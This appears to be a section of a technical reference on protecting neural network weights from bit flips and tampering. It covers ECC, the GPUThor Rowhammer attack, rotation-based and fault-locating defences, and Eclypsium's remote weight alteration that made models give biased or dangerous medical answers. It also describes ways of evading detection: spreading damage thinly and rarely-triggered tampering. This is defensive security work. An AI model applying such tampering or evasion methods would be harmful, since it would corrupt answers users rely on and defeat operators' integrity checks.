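Every position number is a sum of one or more of 1, 2 and 4. Check bit 1 covers the positions whose sum includes 1, which are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Check bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The memory sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. Since 5 = 1 + 4, a flip in position 5 makes checks 1 and 4 fail, and adding the numbers of the failed checks gives the position of the error. An extra bit makes the number of 1s in the whole block even, which distinguishes one flip from two.

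| Flipped positions | Failed checks | Their sum | Number of 1s in the block | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | Even | Nothing |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 back |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | 3 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | 4 | Odd | Flips position 4 and reports a repair |

With three flips, the error looks the same as a single flip in position 4. The memory therefore flips that bit too, adding a fourth error, and returns 0010. The weight changes from 5 to 2, and no error is reported.

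Real memories protect data in longer blocks, which takes fewer check bits per bit of data. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, infer that the NVIDIA workstation cards they studied use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, or 6.25 per cent more memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report that this protection slows running a network on one of these cards by up to 10 per cent.

That trade-off is very favorable for independent random flips. At the monthly bit error rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ estimated earlier for HBM2 memory, a 16-gigabyte model without ECC suffers about 64 flips a month. The chance that two of them land in the same block is about one in 400,000. But this calculation assumes that flips are independent, and a defective circuit or a deliberate attack can put several side by side.

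### What GPUThor did to ECC

GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues disclosed publicly in August 2026, is a form of Rowhammer that causes far more bit flips than earlier attacks on graphics cards. They tested four NVIDIA workstation models with ECC switched off and counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. They found 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes, which ECC could have detected but not repaired, and two cases of three flips, which it could have missed. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports these counts as results with ECC on.

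The researchers could switch ECC on for only one of the cards, an A6000, where they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair and one triple error that it miscorrected to a wrong value. Silent damage can therefore get past ECC, although one case is too few to estimate how often. ECC turned nearly all of the remaining multi-bit damage into crashes, about one an hour. For a language model, a crash is much better than a wrong weight, but each crash stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Programs could also go on reading the damaged data for about ten milliseconds after ECC had detected it.

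The attack did not work on the cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory that the team tried, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Large data-centre GPUs use HBM, but these results don't settle whether they are vulnerable, because the team designed the attack around the older cards.

NVIDIA previously recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. According to a summary of its new security notice by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, NVIDIA no longer treats ECC as sufficient by itself. It now also recommends isolation by the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, and advises operators to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors. Monitoring can also miss problems because, according to Lin and colleagues, the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, and a silent error does not trigger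 the replacement of a faulty memory row.

Stronger error-correcting codes would help. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* used neutron beams to cause errors in GPU memory and designed codes for the error patterns that appeared. The best code reduced the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with a code that corrects one flipped bit and detects two. That figure applies to errors caused by radiation, and bit flips caused by an attacker may follow other patterns.

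### Spreading out the effect of a flipped bit

The collapses that Liu and Chen observed came from flips in weights that multiply extreme inputs. Their defence, Rotated Robustness, leaves the flips alone and spreads each extreme input over many weights. It replaces a pair of inputs (a, b) with

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

and changes the corresponding pair of weights in the same way. The output does not change. With inputs (6, 0) and weights (2, 1), the original sum is 12. The mixed inputs are about (4.24, 4.24) and the mixed weights about (2.12, 0.71), and the two products are 9 and 3, which again add up to 12. But an error of 1 in the first weight used to change the sum by 6, and it now changes it by only 4.24.

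Repeating the mixing over larger groups spreads the input further. After k rounds, one input occupies 2ᵏ positions, and its size in each is its original size divided by √(2ᵏ). Nine rounds spread an input of 6 over 512 positions, with a size of about 0.27 in each. In matrix notation, the method uses a rotation Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity, so that

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where X contains the inputs and W the weights. The engineer calculates QᵀW once, rounds it to eight bits and stores it in place of W. The model then has to rotate its inputs every time it runs. To save computation, the method measures which inputs reach extreme values on sample text and mixes those most thoroughly.

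Rotation spreads the harm from weight errors more evenly but doesn't reduce the total. It preserves the sum of the squared inputs, so an error of fixed size in a randomly chosen weight causes the same average squared error in the weighted sum as before. The rotated layer behaves like the averaging network from the beginning of this reference, while the original layer behaves more like the copying network.

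Liu and Chen compared several defences on the same models. The table also includes QuaRot, a rotation method that other researchers had already developed to make rounding more accurate. The random trials cover four models, and the search for damaging bits covers eight. The numbers of flips needed to recreate a failure come from three models that a single known flip ruins. The times come from four models on one type of data-centre GPU.

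| Defence | Collapses in 4,000 random trials | Chosen flips needed to push perplexity above 100 | Flips needed to recreate a known one-bit failure | Extra time to read a prompt (%) | Extra time per generated token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 2 to 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FaR | 0 | at most 46 | 1 to 6 | 149 to 759 | 51 to 221 |
| RADAR | 4,000 | at most 100 | 2 | 2 to 5 | −1 to 131 |
| QuaRot | 0 | 40 to more than 100 | 2,714 to 12,341 | 14 to 68 | 4 to 15 |
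| Rotated Robustness | 0 | 79 to more than 100 | 1,906 to 12,197 | 5 to 14 | 0.5 to 10 |

The random trials give the strongest evidence for Qwen2.5-7B, which had nearly all of the 38 collapses without rotation and none with it. The other three models rarely collapsed even without rotation, so the absence of collapses with it is weak evidence. But their worst results did improve with rotation. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the highest perplexity fell from 934 to 6.4.

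Most of the benefit comes from rotation in general, since QuaRot did about as well as Rotated Robustness on five of the eight models in the search. Rotated Robustness did better on the three smallest and was faster at reading prompts. An engineer who uses QuaRot for compression may therefore already have much of this protection.

Liu and Chen considered an attacker who knows the defence, but their test was narrow. It counted the flips needed to reproduce one particular failure of the unprotected model, and such an attacker could cause a different failure if that were easier. Their search for damaging bits is more informative because they repeated it on each protected model, using that model's own gradients. Six of the eight models survived 100 flips chosen this way. However, Liu and Chen used only one search method, and a better one might need fewer flips to break a model.

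Both tests also allow changes only to the eight-bit weights in the model's large matrices. They exclude the scales, the normalization parameters and the data that describe the rotation, which a well-informed attacker would probably attack first. These numbers take up very little space. With one four-byte scale for every 4,096 eight-bit weights, for example, keeping two spare copies of each scale adds about 0.2 per cent to the storage.

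### Finding the damage and repairing it

Karamat and colleagues designed BitFlipScope for language models that are already damaged. If the engineer has a clean copy, the program runs both models on the same text and compares their intermediate results after each transformer layer. The results agree up to the damaged layer and then diverge. The program then compares the parts of that layer, uses hashes to find which table of weights has changed, and checks only that table number by number. In a model with 16 layers, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged weights restored the original accuracy in every case they tested.

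When no clean copy is available, the program multiplies the contribution of one block at a time by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and records the loss. Scaling a healthy block changes the loss only slightly. If the block is damaged, strengthening it raises the loss sharply and weakening it lowers the loss. The program then switches off the block that shows this pattern most clearly. With eight factors and 32 blocks, the search takes 256 runs over a set of test questions, but Karamat and colleagues found that two factors, or 64 runs, would have been enough.

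| Model | Accuracy when intact (%) | After one flip (%) | After switching off the block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0 | 3.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0 | 3.9 | 56.0 |

They describe this as recovering at least 80 per cent of the lost accuracy. But guessing would score about 25 per cent on these four-choice questions, and the repaired models keep roughly 70 per cent of their original advantage over guessing. The figures may also overstate how well the repair works, because it removes a whole layer to get rid of one bad bit, and multiple-choice scores miss much of the harm from missing layers. The repair makes sense as a way to keep a system running until someone can reload the weights.

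Karamat and colleagues chose the bits to flip with an existing search that does not account for BitFlipScope, and they damaged only one or two blocks at a time. The version of BitFlipScope that works without a clean copy looks for blocks that respond differently from the typical block. Milder damage spread over many blocks could be harder to find, and an attacker who knew the method would have reason to try it. Comparing hashes of all the weights with those of a clean copy would not have this weakness.

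### When an intruder writes the weights

All of these defences except access control assume that the weights were disturbed by accident or by force. An intruder who can write to memory normally does not need to flip bits. ECC memory calculates new check bits whenever a program writes a value, so if an intruder replaces a weight of 5 with 2, the memory detects no error. A range check also accepts the new weight, and an intruder who can rewrite every weight can undo a rotation.

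In October 2026 the company Eclypsium demonstrated such tampering on NVIDIA equipment. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the company's researchers remotely altered the weights of a running model. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attacks took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of them. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), describes an attacker who controls a "sufficiently privileged component" of the computer and changes the weights after the usual checks on the model file.

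NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route. The two positions are compatible. Access protections can stop a compromised device from writing to memory it has no right to use, but only if the operator has switched them on and the intruder does not control the component that enforces them. Eclypsium sells security products for AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing the danger, while NVIDIA has one in playing it down. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's website, says that NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration, which makes it unlikely that the basic result is wrong.

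GPUThor shows how the two kinds of attack can be combined. Lin and colleagues used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control access to memory, which gave them control of the host computer even with ECC on. An intruder with that control can write whatever weights they like.

Confidential computing reduces an intruder's opportunities by encrypting memory and running the model in a sealed-off part of the machine. According to *NVIDIA's Trust & Threat Model*, this keeps administrators and other privileged outsiders from reading the weights, but it does not cover physical attacks or vulnerable software inside the sealed part. A keyed hash of the weights in memory is therefore still useful, provided a separate machine holds the key and the correct hash. The intruder must also be unable to tamper with the program that reads the weights for the check, because an altered program could return the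 original values.

### Choosing measures for a small medical device

Suppose a wearable heart monitor uses a network with 10,000 eight-bit weights to decide when to sound an alarm. The monitor runs on a battery for ten years, nobody can retrain the network in use, and a missed alarm could be fatal. The main dangers are random bit flips and failing memory cells. Tampering is most likely to come through a software update.

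The network is small enough to test thoroughly. It has 80,000 stored bits, so trying every single-bit flip on 1,000 heart recordings takes 80 million runs, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. A verifier like the one by Zhang and colleagues can also handle networks of about this size. Training with injected flips and a limit on the weights takes little extra effort here, and it protects the device between a flip and its repair.

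Three copies of the weights take up only 30 kilobytes. The device can keep them in separate memory blocks, take a majority vote on each bit and write the result back to all three. How often it does this matters a great deal. A very pessimistic assumption is that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping per day.

| Protection | Chance of at least one wrong bit |
|---|---|
| One copy | 8% per day |
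| Three copies, repaired daily | about 0.00002% per day, or 0.09% in ten years |
| Three copies, never repaired | 96% in ten years |

Without repairs, bit flips build up until two copies are wrong in the same place. Permanent faults need a different response, because rewriting a dead memory cell doesn't fix it. If the same bit in one copy keeps differing from the other copies, the device should move that copy to another part of memory and tell the patient to have the device serviced.

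Voting on the stored weights does not check the processor, so the device should also run a few recordings with known answers every day. A digital signature on each update guards against the most likely form of tampering. Rotation and fault-locating software would add complexity without much benefit, since the device can already repair itself from clean copies.

### Choosing measures for a language model in a data centre

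For a language model with eight billion parameters that serves many customers from many GPUs, running three copies of every request would triple the computing bill. Retraining with injected faults would also be expensive, and hard to justify unless the operator plans to run the chips at a voltage low enough to cause errors.

The first protections should be ECC and IOMMU isolation, on data-centre GPUs that strangers cannot share. Eight-bit weights should come next if tests show that the model keeps its abilities, because they remove the exponent bits that ECC might fail to protect. Judging by Liu and Chen's measurements, a rotation adds 5 to 14 per cent to the time needed to read prompts. It is most useful for a model that collapses in random tests. The scales and normalization parameters need spare copies in either case.

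The operator also has to detect damage that gets past these defences. Generating a token requires reading nearly every weight, so checking the weights each time is slow. RADAR more than doubled the time per token on the two largest models tested. Checking a keyed hash once an hour adds far less overhead, but altered weights can produce answers for up to an hour before the next check. When a check fails, the operator should take the machine out of service and reload the model from a clean copy, since switching off a block would leave customers with a weaker model.

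An operator can also send 1 per cent of prompts to a second machine and compare the answers, with both models set to choose the most probable token. If damage changes half of a machine's answers, the comparison reveals it after about 200 prompts on average. If an intruder has altered the weights so that only one prompt in a million gets a different answer, detection takes about 100 million prompts. Comparing answers is therefore a good way to catch a failing GPU, but for tampering like Eclypsium's the operator has to rely on access control and the hash.
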